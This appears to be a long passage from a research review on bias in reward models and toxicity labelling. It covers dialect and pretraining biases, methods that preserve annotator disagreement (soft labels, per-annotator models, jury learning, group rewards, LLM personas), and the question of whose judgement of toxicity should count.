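The Bradley-Terry formula is another reason to expect unstable results when only the question changes, because it uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore raise or lower every score after an AAE question by one point and fit the preference data equally well. Elle's differences between questions include this arbitrary amount, which could explain why they change direction between tasks and models.

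The amount also has no effect in RLHF when the language model has to find the best response to a given prompt, since every response to that prompt gets the same bonus. It would matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example to remove low-scoring conversations from a dataset.

Elle could address this with the same multiple-choice problems. If the correct answer's lead over a wrong answer were smaller when the question was in AAE, the dialect would be weakening the model's judgement in a way that affects training. Mire and colleagues found a difference of this kind, a four-point drop in accuracy. Testing the newer models on prompts and responses written by AAE speakers would show whether that drop persists.

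### Do the biases come from pretraining?

A reward model may pick up bias from its annotators, but it may also keep associations that its starting language model learned from its training text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

They first examined ten leading reward models, each built from one of Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how the models scored words that psychologists had sorted by the values they express. Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "family", higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as one would expect if the scores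 reflect values.

They also compared how the models ranked moral words. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Sanctity, also called purity, is the value closest to religion. But Gemma-based models ranked sanctity words higher for negative questions too. They may score these words highly whatever the question, so this result is weak evidence that they favour sanctity itself more.

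Public reward models differ in many ways besides their starting point. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. The difference in agency and communion words was largest early in training and then narrowed. With about 77,000 pairs, it levelled off above zero about a third of the way through. The annotators' choices cannot explain the remaining difference, because they were identical for both models.

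The same difference was already present in the language models before any reward training. The researchers divided the probability a Llama model gave each word by the probability a Gemma model gave it, and treated the logarithm of this ratio as a reward, as DPO does. Across all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", which means that Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" relative to Gemma.

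More preference data reduced the gap, but in these experiments it took about 100,000 pairs or more to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together. Reward models built from Qwen, a family of language models from China, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Other researchers' Llama and Gemma reward models still differed from each other after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

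Some datasets used in research on annotators, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2, have only 10,000 to 12,000 pairs. A reward model trained on one group's choices from a dataset that small would probably keep much of its starting model's outlook. However, the experiments used one-word answers to abstract questions, so the starting model's influence on ordinary, longer responses may be smaller or larger.

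Pretraining could also contribute to the dialect bias. All nine pretrained language models that Elle tested gave AAE text a lower probability than standard English with the same meaning. The average gap in log probability was 0.56, which makes the probability of each piece of AAE text about 43% lower. A reward model built from such a model might be worse at interpreting AAE from the start. Preference data would do little to correct this because it contains very little AAE, as Mire and colleagues found.

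### Or from AI-written labels?

AI systems supplied part of the preference data for some of these reward models. According to Ghazaryan and Dönmez, the data for InternLM2-7B contains more than 2.4 million preference pairs, some annotated by humans and some synthesised by AI. For INF-ORM-70B, GPT-4o rated how much better the preferred response was in each pair, and these ratings determined the pair's weight in training. A bias in such a model could come from a human annotator, the AI system that supplied the labels, or the people who wrote that system's instructions.

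The effects of AI labels and pretraining can also be hard to separate. If a language model that favours mainstream English picks the preferred responses, its pretraining affects the preference data for the next reward model. Two reward models built on different pretrained models could share a bias because the same AI system labelled their data.

Comparing finished models gives only limited help in separating these causes. INF-ORM-70B and Skywork-8B both start from Llama 3.1 and were trained on versions of the same preference data. Yet on WinoGender, Skywork-8B scored the female version of a sentence higher than the male one in only 27% of pairs, while INF-ORM-70B did so in 47%. The models also differ in size and training method, and either could explain the gap.

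The link between high benchmark scores and avoiding stereotypes about race and religion is similarly ambiguous. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that it disappears when they compare models only within the same family. A model's family predicts these preferences better than its benchmark score. Pretraining could explain this, but so could preference data, which is often related within a family.

Two of the reward models in Elle's audit come closer to a controlled comparison. The research institute Ai2 built one from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and the other from the version Meta had further trained to follow instructions. The first gave scores 0.41 points higher after standard English questions, while the second gave scores 0.19 points higher after AAE questions. If Ai2 used the same preference data for both, its annotators cannot have caused the reversal. But preference data does not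 determine how scores differ between prompts, so the reversal may have no effect on a chatbot.

To measure how much the starting model and the labels each contribute, researchers would need to vary both in the same experiment. They could train Llama and Gemma reward models on the same response pairs, using separate sets of choices from very religious annotators, non-religious annotators and a language model. If the two Llama models trained on human choices differed less from each other than from their Gemma counterparts, the starting model would matter more than the annotators' religiosity for those pairs.

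## Do methods that keep the disagreement work?

Methods that keep annotators' disagreement usually predict individual ratings better than a model that makes one prediction for everybody. Most of the gain comes from learning each annotator's habits rather than from knowing the annotator's group. The methods do worst for people with unusual opinions. There is much less evidence for reward models, because few preference datasets record who made each choice.

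In an approach called perspectivism, researchers treat disagreement on subjective tasks as information to keep through training and testing. The simplest method keeps only the number of annotators who chose each answer. Others also keep which annotators chose it, and some add the annotators' characteristics.

### Soft labels

Three of the five annotators in the "weirdo" example rated the comment at least "moderately toxic", so its soft label is 0.6. A classifier outputs a probability q that the comment is toxic, and training adjusts q to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

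loss = −[0.6 × log q + 0.4 × log(1 − q)]

This loss is lowest when q is 0.6. A majority label replaces 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0, which leaves a loss of −log q. Training then pushes q towards 1, so the classifier learns to be as confident about a three-to-two vote as about a unanimous one.

When three of five annotators label a comment "toxic" and two label it "not toxic", the loss on the soft label equals the average loss on the five individual labels. If every comment has the same number of annotators, a classifier that isn't given the annotators' identities therefore learns the same thing from soft labels as from individual labels. Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, but this isn't evidence that a model needs to be given those identities.

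*Beyond Consensus* describes a variant that trains the classifier on the majority label and the soft label together, so that the soft label keeps the classifier from becoming overconfident about ambiguous texts.

Soft labels from small panels are noisy. If a large population is evenly split over whether a comment is toxic, the share of five random annotators who call it toxic will differ from 50% by an average of 19 percentage points. A soft label of 0.6 also doesn't show whether the three annotators who called the comment toxic had anything in common, such as being religious.

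### One output per annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) kept track of who gave each label. Their classifier uses a shared language model, BERT, to turn a post into 768 numbers. A small separate layer for each annotator then predicts that person's label from those numbers. During training, each post updates the shared model and the layers of the annotators who labelled it. For a new post, the classifier predicts every annotator's label and takes a majority vote.

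They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The table shows how well three methods predicted the majority label.

| Method | F1 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Train on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| Shared model, one output per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |

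Sharing most of the model across annotators helps because each annotator's layer benefits from posts that other people labelled. A separate model for each annotator learns only from the posts that person labelled, and some annotators labelled far fewer than others.

Part of the gain over majority labels may come from a different balance between false alarms and missed posts. The majority-label classifier flagged about 39% more posts than the majority of annotators did, while the classifier with one output per annotator flagged about as many as they did. The per-annotator classifier had higher precision (59% against 50%) but lower recall (60% against 69%). Raising the majority-label classifier's cut-off might have achieved some of the same improvement.

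The method also needs many labels per person. With 768 inputs and two possible answers, each annotator's layer has 1,538 values to learn. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each, but most people in the survey by Kumar and colleagues rated only about 20 comments. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues met this problem in a dataset of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, where 29 of the 82 annotators had given fewer than 1,000 training labels. Their method beat majority labels on only two of six emotions. When they kept only the other 53 annotators, it did better than majority labels on four of the six, though most of the differences were within the normal variation between training runs.

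Predicting every annotator's answer also shows how divided people are likely to be. The variance of the predicted answers is 0 if they are unanimous and 0.25 if they are evenly split. On the Gab posts, the average variance was 0.049 when the classifier's prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a platform could send high-variance posts to human moderators. But Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a simpler model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well. Separate outputs for each annotator are therefore worth having mainly when it matters who disagrees.

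### Grouping annotators and shrinking the model

One response to sparse data is to group annotators who label alike. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how often each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labelled, corrected for chance, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar annotators. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, the algorithm sorted 11 annotators into three clusters. A majority vote within each cluster then decides that cluster's label for a text, and the model learns a separate output for each cluster. The method needs only anonymous annotator numbers, so researchers don't have to ask about religion or politics.

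Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, sentiment and emotion, Belay and colleagues report better classification with clusters than with majority labels or individual annotators. However, they scored the methods against the overall majority label, so a higher score shows that the clusters helped predict the majority, but not that minority opinions survived. For practical reasons, they also set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators that any text has, which may have little to do with how many viewpoints exist. Since people differ so much in strictness, the clusters may often separate strict annotators from lenient ones rather than people with different values.

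Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, kept individual annotators but reduced the number of values to train. Their method leaves the language model's weights W fixed and adds a small correction for each annotator:

new weights = W + B × A

A and B are narrow matrices. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, W has 589,824 values, while the narrowest correction used has only 3,072. A second network, called a hypernetwork, produces A and B from the annotator's number, so the annotators share most of what it learns. On datasets of offensive language, irony and hate speech, this method performed about as well as two specialised methods while training far fewer values.

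Ignatev and colleagues also explain why a model that ignores individual annotators can be hard to outperform. If seven of ten annotators give the same answer, predicting that answer for everybody is right 70% of the time. Most texts in these datasets have a clear majority, so a method that handles contested texts better may gain little on average and may lose some accuracy on the easy ones.

### Choosing a jury

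Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person who deploys a classifier decide whose judgement it should follow. They used Kumar and colleagues' data, and the system works as follows:

1. The practitioner assigns 12 seats to people with particular traits, such as six very religious and six non-religious jurors.
2. The system randomly draws annotators with those traits from the dataset.
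3. A model predicts how each of them would rate the comment, using the text, the person's traits and that person's other ratings.
4. The average of the 12 predictions is the jury's verdict.
5. The system repeats this with 100 random juries and reports the median verdict.

Suppose that one comment's predicted ratings, on the scale from 0 to 4, average 0.8 among non-religious annotators and 1.3 among very religious ones, with a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group. These numbers are invented, but the half-point gap is about what the survey's religion effect would imply. Gordon and colleagues count a comment as toxic if the verdict is 1 or higher.

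| Very religious jurors, out of 12 | Median verdict | Share of juries at 1 or higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 28% | Not toxic |
| 4 | 0.97 | 46% | Not toxic |
| 6 | 1.05 | 56% | Toxic |
| 12 | 1.30 | 81% | Toxic |

The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict. Here, replacing two of the six very religious jurors with non-religious ones would reverse it. Even so, 44% of the evenly mixed juries would have called the comment harmless, because people within each group differ so much.

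Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions against annotators' real ratings of 5,000 comments that the model had not seen. The average error is in points on the same scale.

| What the model knows | Average error |
|---|---|
| Only the comment | 0.90 |
| The comment and the annotator's traits | 0.81 |
| The comment, the traits and which annotator it is | 0.61 |

Knowing annotators' traits reduced the error by 0.09 points, and knowing the individual annotator reduced it by another 0.20. The error fell most for the people whom the ordinary classifier predicted worst. For Black annotators, it fell from 1.12 to 0.65, which nearly closed the gap with Asian annotators, whose error fell from 0.83 to 0.62.

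Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries by race, gender and politics. The share of non-white people in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset. The juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments, and the original annotators disagreed more often on these comments. But the juries and the classifier also used different models. Comparing the moderators' juries with juries that matched the dataset's make-up would show how many verdicts changed because of who was on the jury.

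The moderators could not choose jurors by religiosity, although the dataset records it. Choosing them this way would change few verdicts on everyday comments that religious and non-religious people rate similarly. It would matter most for comments rated near the cut-off, as in the example.

### Asking the group that a comment targets

A practitioner may not know which jury should judge a comment. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated the choice with two models. One predicts which group the comment might harm. The other predicts an annotator's rating from the comment and a written description of the annotator, such as "is politically independent, is a parent, and thinks religion is very important". Together, they predict how annotators from the targeted group would rate the comment.

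Fleisig and colleagues also used Kumar and colleagues' data. Besides demographics, the descriptions of annotators could include survey answers about which websites they used, whether they had seen or received toxic comments, and whether they considered such comments a problem.

| Information about the annotator | Average error for individual ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Importance of religion only | 0.92 |
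| Race only | 0.88 |
| Whether toxic comments are a problem, only | 0.87 |
| All demographics | 0.79 |
| All survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Demographics and survey answers together reduced the error by 22%. Giving the model only the importance of religion to the annotator did not reduce it, even though religiosity has the largest odds ratio of any demographic trait in the same data. That fits the earlier calculation that religiosity explains only about 2% of the variation in a typical contested case. Small differences in this table mean little, because the training was probably somewhat unstable. Giving the model only the annotator's gender raised the error to 1.0, and an uninformative input should not raise it that much.

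The 22% improvement may also come partly from the model recognising individual annotators. Fleisig and colleagues tested it on new comments but not on new people. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full description nearly always identified one person. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found with other datasets that a model can use such a profile as a substitute for an identification number. Adding an identification number made Fleisig and colleagues' model worse, which counts against this explanation, but that may be because a language model gets little meaning from an arbitrary number. Testing the model on people it had not trained on would settle the question.

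For annotators in the targeted group, the error in predicting their average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59, also a 22% improvement. The system is less reliable at finding the right group. In 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the groups it named were exactly right in 58% and at least partly right in 81%. Religious targets made up 23% of the groups it missed.

Another problem is that the survey did not record which religion annotators belonged to. If a comment insults Muslims, the system may correctly identify the target, but it cannot find the Muslim annotators.

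### Rewards for a group or a user

Developers could apply similar ideas to reward models. A group-conditioned reward model takes the group g as an extra input and uses the Bradley-Terry formula separately within each group:

P(A preferred to B in group g) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(r(A, g) − r(B, g)))]

Training adjusts the scores to make each group's choices as probable as possible. In the earlier example, where 70% of annotators usually chose response A and the other 30% usually chose B, an ordinary reward model gave A a small lead for everyone. A group-conditioned model would score A 2.2 points above B for the first group and 2.2 points below B for the second.

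The language model then needs the user's group as an input. Letting users choose a setting themselves may be reasonable, but guessing their religion from their messages would be unreliable and intrusive.

Conditioning on a group can also recreate the majority problem inside the group. Suppose that 57% of religious annotators' choices favour A, which gives A a lead of 0.28. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the formula for the ideal trained model makes A about 17 times as likely as B, so religious users would get A 94% of the time even though 43% of the group's choices favoured B. Such a model would misrepresent more people when the group difference is weaker.

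A user-conditioned reward avoids this by learning from each person's own choices. One way to do it with little data is to combine a few scores that all users share:

r(A, user) = w₁ × r₁(A) + w₂ × r₂(A) + … + wₖ × rₖ(A)

One shared score might reflect caution and another brevity. The weights w₁ to wₖ express how much each quality matters to this user. With ten shared scores, the developer estimates only ten numbers for a new user instead of a whole reward model. The shared scores must still cover the ways people differ, and they may miss a rare preference.

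Results with real groups are modest so far. In 2026, Oh and colleagues trained country-specific reward models that were on average 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the general model. Reward models for individuals have even less data to learn from.

### Rewards for the worst-off group

If one model has to serve everybody, developers can try to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. In symbols, they choose the language model that maximises:

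(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the starting model)

As before, β is the weight of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The table adds a compromise response, C, to the example. The scores are invented, but the gaps between A and B match the two groups' choices.

| Response | Group with 70% of people | Group with 30% of people | Average over all people | Worst-off group |
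|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0.44 | −1.1 |
| B | −1.1 | 1.1 | −0.44 | −1.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Maximising the average favours A, while the worst-group objective favours C. Without a compromise, a model trained on the worst-group objective would do best by writing A and B equally often, whatever the sizes of the groups.

A related method trains a single, shared reward model to minimise the prediction loss of the worst-predicted group instead of the average loss. In this example, ordinary training gives a loss of 0.48 for the larger group and 1.01 for the smaller. The worst-group version would give A and B equal scores, which makes both losses 0.69. Reinforcement learning would then leave the language model's original preference between A and B unchanged. This protects the minority from the majority's choice but discards a good prediction for 70% of people.

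The worst-group reward has a weakness because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores fits that group's choices equally well, but it can change which group seems worst off. Developers therefore need to set a common zero, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model's responses. Even with a common zero, the sizes of a group's scores reflect how consistently its members choose rather than how much they care.

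When careless annotators make a group's choices mostly random, every response gets nearly the same score for that group, so its reward hardly rises whatever the model writes. The objective may then concentrate on that group even though training can barely raise its reward. This is more likely with very narrow groups, such as young conservative Hindus in one country, because each has so few annotators.

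### Language models as substitute annotators

Asking a language model to play different people would be much cheaper than hiring them. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) gave two small language models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, short descriptions of imaginary people, such as "a French postgraduate student focusing on multidisciplinary research", and asked the models to rate posts from Sap and colleagues' studies.

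The models' agreement with the human majority varied much more across 1,000 personas than across 1,000 runs without personas. When the researchers ran the same persona 30 times, its level of agreement stayed much the same. But the variation between personas may not resemble the variation between people. With Mistral, personas described as appreciative or helpful agreed best with the human majority, while with Qwen, critical and sceptical personas did. The majority vote of a larger crowd of personas was also no closer to the human majority.

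Fröhling and colleagues then tested whether the personas reproduce known differences. They added either "black" or "conservative" to neutral descriptions, such as a receptionist at a boutique hotel. The table shows the average toxicity ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Posts | Model | Black personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | Qwen | 3.39 | 3.43 |
| African American English | Mistral | 2.67 | 2.76 |
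| Anti-Black | Qwen | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Anti-Black | Mistral | 4.51 | 4.58 |

Three of the four differences are in the direction Sap and colleagues' work would suggest, but all four are smaller than 0.1. Only Qwen's effects on anti-Black posts were statistically significant. Switching between the two language models changed the ratings of posts in African American English by about 0.7 points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the persona.

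Results on individual posts were more encouraging. Qwen's Black personas rated a greeting that used a reclaimed slur 2.31 points less toxic than its conservative personas did. The model had evidently learned something about who uses the word and how. But this is the most extreme case the researchers found, and the difference could also reflect a stereotype.

Newer models may do better, but the evidence that *Beyond Consensus* gathered in 2026 is mixed. Language models' judgements tend to vary less than people's and depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of model. In one study, asking a model to reason step by step helped it predict disagreement. In another, long reasoning mainly helped the model settle on a final answer rather than estimate how many people would choose each one. This seriously limits the use of models as substitute annotators, which are meant to show how people differ.

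Persona ratings are also a poor way to study religiosity. A model that rates comments more strictly when it plays a very religious person may do so because its training text describes religious people as strict. Researchers would need real religious annotators to check the result, which removes most of the money saved by using personas.

### How well do the methods predict individuals?

Two comparisons cover many methods at once. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a competition in which fifteen teams predicted soft labels, individual annotators' answers, or both. The four datasets cover irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another, but not toxicity.

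For soft labels with separate categories, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If a system predicts that 70% of annotators will see irony and 60% do, the distance is 0.1 for "irony" plus 0.1 for "no irony", or 0.2. For graded scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the answers are on the scale.

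On irony, the best system had an average distance of 0.422, so its predicted share was off by 21 percentage points on average. Always predicting the most common distribution gave 0.518, an error of 26 points. Some of the error is unavoidable because, with about five annotators per text, chance alone can move the actual share by almost 20 points when opinion is divided.

The next table shows the error in predicting individual answers. For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong predictions. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average distance between the predicted and real ratings, as a share of the scale.

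| Task | Annotators | Ratings per annotator | Error of always giving the commonest answer | Error of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | About 190 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | About 40 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| Inference | 4 | About 480 | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 500 | 36.2% | 8.0% |

The systems did very well on the two datasets with only four annotators. Those annotators had explained their answers in writing, and the best systems used the explanations, which toxicity datasets rarely contain. The irony dataset is the most like toxicity datasets in having many annotators and yes-or-no answers, and on it only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

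The overall winner, Opt-ICL, prompted a large language model with as many of the annotator's earlier answers as possible. These examples produced large gains, while demographics added almost nothing. A smaller model from another team improved when it received annotators' nationality and ethnicity. As Leonardelli and colleagues point out, every annotator in the test also appeared in training, so the competition does not show how well the systems would predict a new person's answers. Developers need to know this because most of their users have never rated anything.

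People are also not fully predictable. *Beyond Consensus* cites research in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. At that rate, if the answers are yes or no and every text is equally uncertain for the annotator, even a perfect model of that person would be right only about 85% of the time.

### Who gets the worst predictions?

The second comparison, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* by Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including several of hate speech and offensive language. The algorithms learned from people's past ratings and did not use demographics.

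The researchers calculated a disagreement score for each annotator by taking the share of other raters who gave a different answer on each text and averaging it over all shared texts. For example, if three of the four other raters gave a different answer, the score for that text is 0.75. They then used a regression to test whether this score, or the number of texts an annotator had rated, was associated with the algorithms' errors on that annotator. The regression compared annotators within the same dataset and for the same algorithm.

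A disagreement score one standard deviation higher was associated with a normalised squared error 0.025 higher (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 4, that is a difference of 0.4 in squared error, which would raise a typical error of 1.0 points to about 1.2. The pattern remained when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

So the methods designed to preserve minority opinions predict those opinions least accurately. The algorithms may be ignoring coherent minority views, but the errors could also come from annotators who click at random, since they too often disagree with others and no algorithm can predict random answers. Researchers could test this by asking annotators to rate some texts twice. The methods' accuracy for annotators who disagree with others but repeat their own ratings would show whether the methods fail people with different standards.

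These results do not show that religious annotators get worse predictions. In the earlier example, 44% of very religious annotators and 30% of non-religious ones would flag a comment. In a mostly non-religious pool, a very religious annotator would disagree with a random colleague about 48% of the time, compared with 42% for a non-religious one. Religiosity alone would therefore make an annotator only slightly more unusual.

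Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between how many texts people had rated and how well the algorithms predicted their ratings. Similarly, the LeWiDi systems gained more on sarcasm than on irony, even though the sarcasm data had fewer ratings per person. But neither result shows that extra ratings are useless. People who rate many texts may differ in other ways from those who rate few, and nobody tested the effect of removing some of the same person's ratings.

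### Costs and missing identifiers

Most of these methods need little extra computing. Training on the Gab posts, for example, took two more minutes. Annotation is more expensive. Kumar and colleagues paid $1 for 20 ratings, or 25 cents for the five ratings of each comment, which comes to about $27,000 for the dataset before fees. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos recommend 20 annotators per comment for tracing disagreement to groups, which would raise the total to about $108,000. Developers could limit the cost by collecting five ratings first and adding more only where people disagree.

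For preference data, the more basic obstacle is that most datasets do not reliably show which annotator made which choice. If developers kept several choices for each pair, others can still train on the share of annotators who preferred each response. But without knowing who made each choice, they cannot learn one person's preferences, cluster similar annotators or calculate a group's reward. If the company or its contractor did not save this information, no one can recover it later.

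Giving each annotator in a new dataset a random code would take almost no effort and would be enough for clustering and for user-level rewards. Studying religiosity would require one more survey question. The main drawback of such questions is the risk to privacy, because a few answers can identify a person, and annotators' profiles in Fleisig and colleagues' study were nearly unique. In the same study, race, the kinds of social media people used and their opinion of toxic comments together predicted ratings as well as the full set of demographics did, with an error of 0.79. This suggests that a dataset meant only for predicting ratings could leave out religion, but one meant for testing whether religious people get a fair result would need to include it.

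## Whose judgement of toxicity should count?

Even with a record of disagreement, developers must still decide which annotators a model should follow. They have four main options: represent the whole population, defer to the people a text targets, write a rule and train annotators to apply it, or exclude judgements that rest on prejudice. Each gives poor results for some texts, and a combination is easier to defend than any one alone.

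Suppose that devout annotators flag an invented joke in which God swears about how badly the human knee turned out, and most others don't. The study by Sap and colleagues includes the post "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", which is the kind of post that people with racist beliefs tend to find less offensive. In both cases, a group's beliefs shift its ratings, and an odds ratio would look much the same. Yet many people would want to respect the devout annotators' judgement and disregard the racist annotators' judgement. Treating the two groups differently needs a moral argument, because the statistics don't provide a reason to do so.

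### Recording opinions or applying a standard

A dataset's creators first have to decide what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two purposes. Descriptive labelling records what annotators themselves think, as a survey does. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply a stated standard whether or not they agree with it.

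If annotators disagree over a joke about God, the disagreement is a finding in a descriptive dataset but a fault in a prescriptive one, where it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines don't cover such jokes. Röttger and colleagues object to datasets that fit neither type, and say that most datasets in the field are like this. Annotators fill the gaps in vague instructions with their own opinions, so the labels neither show the range of opinion nor apply one standard consistently.

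To illustrate the difference, the researchers had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while the short definition made no clear difference. The figures imply that the less common answer made up about 20% of labels in the first two groups and 17% in the third. If that answer was "hateful" in all three groups, the guidelines hardly changed how many tweets people flagged but made them agree more on which ones.

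### Does a definition help?

An earlier experiment also found that a definition alone does little to improve agreement between annotators. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) showed 20 German tweets about refugees to 56 people. Twenty-five people saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

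| Question | With definition | Without definition |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hate speech? | 32.6% yes | 40.3% yes |
| Should Twitter ban it? | 32.6% yes | 17.6% yes |
| How offensive is it, from 1 to 6? | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, and it was not consistently higher with the definition. Even the researchers, who knew the literature, had reached only 0.38 when they labelled tweets.

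Ross and colleagues conclude that participants partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. Those who saw it gave different answers to the first two questions in only 18 of 500 cases. But the definition listed things Twitter does not allow, so participants may simply have reasoned that Twitter should remove whatever breaks its rules. Their ratings of offensiveness barely differed from the other group's, which suggests the definition changed their view of what to ban more than their reaction to the tweets.

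Later evidence from a related task supports this. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave 354 Americans different definitions of bias and asked them to rate news articles on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating for biased language was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Explaining the same concept at greater length had little effect. Agreement among people given the same definition was still low, with an alpha of only 0.39. So a definition can raise or lower average ratings without making people agree.

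Higher agreement seems to take training or expertise as well. For *HateDay* (2024), a study of hate speech on Twitter, annotators practised on batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7. *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) reports an alpha of 0.623 for ten law students applying legal definitions. These figures show that people can learn to apply a standard consistently, but they aren't evidence that the standard is good.

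### Represent the population

Everyone who has to live with a model's standard arguably deserves an equal say in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from "democratic" labelling, which counts everyone's view, to "expert-driven" labelling, which counts only the views of informed people. It places the setting of community norms near the democratic end.

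An annotator pool rarely resembles the population, but weighting the answers can partly correct for this. If devout people make up 20% of the pool and 40% of the population, each devout annotator's answer gets a weight of 2 and everyone else's a weight of 0.75. Röttger and colleagues warn that a representative sample of opinion on each text would take dozens of annotators, perhaps hundreds.

A harder problem is that the verdict depends on how common a belief is. As an invented example, suppose 70% of devout people and 20% of others would flag the joke, and 30% of people with racist beliefs and 80% of others would flag the racist post.

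| Population | Would flag the joke | Would flag the racist post |
|---|---|---|
| 40% devout, 30% with racist beliefs | 40% | 65% |
| 70% devout, 70% with racist beliefs | 55% | 45% |

A majority vote in the first population allows the joke and flags the racist post, while in the second it does the reverse. Representation protects Black people from the post only if racist beliefs are in the minority.

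A defender could reply that equal say need not mean majority rule. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest combining people's scores with a welfare function, a formula that turns the benefit to each person into one number for the group:

w = [(1 ÷ n) × Σ uᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

Here uᵢ is the benefit to person i, n is the number of people, and α (unrelated to Krippendorff's α) sets how much more weight the formula gives to those who benefit least. When α is 0, the result is the ordinary average. When α is 1, the formula is undefined and the geometric mean replaces it. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the benefit to the worst-off person.

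Suppose a chatbot could tell a joke with or without swearing, and 40% of the population is devout. The version with swearing is worth 2 points to each devout person and 8 to everyone else. The clean version is worth 6 points to each devout person and 5 to everyone else.

| Version | α = 0 | α = 1 | α without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With swearing | 5.6 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Clean | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5 |

The average narrowly favours the swearing, and the other two settings favour the clean joke. Somebody still has to choose α, and all three settings count a racist's pleasure in a racist post as a benefit like any other.

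### Defer to the people a text targets

The people a post attacks often understand it better than outsiders do, and they bear more of the harm. An outsider may miss a coded insult that a member of the group has heard many times. Fleisig and colleagues argue that such lived experience is a form of expertise. They also point out that an annotator whose rating is far from the average is biased only in the statistical sense. If that annotator knows more about the text than the others, the average may be the prejudiced judgement.

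This answer works fairly well for the racist post, because the target is clear. The joke is harder because it mentions God but no group of people, so it may have no target. If believers count as the target, deferring to them gives them a veto over jokes about their religion and, by the same reasoning, over criticism of a powerful church. Believers also disagree with one another, and in the invented figures 30% of the devout would let the joke pass.

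One reply is to defer to targeted people about what a text means and how much it hurts, but let others decide what to do with it. Another is to defer to them only when a text attacks people rather than ideas. Both need a rule for when to stop deferring.

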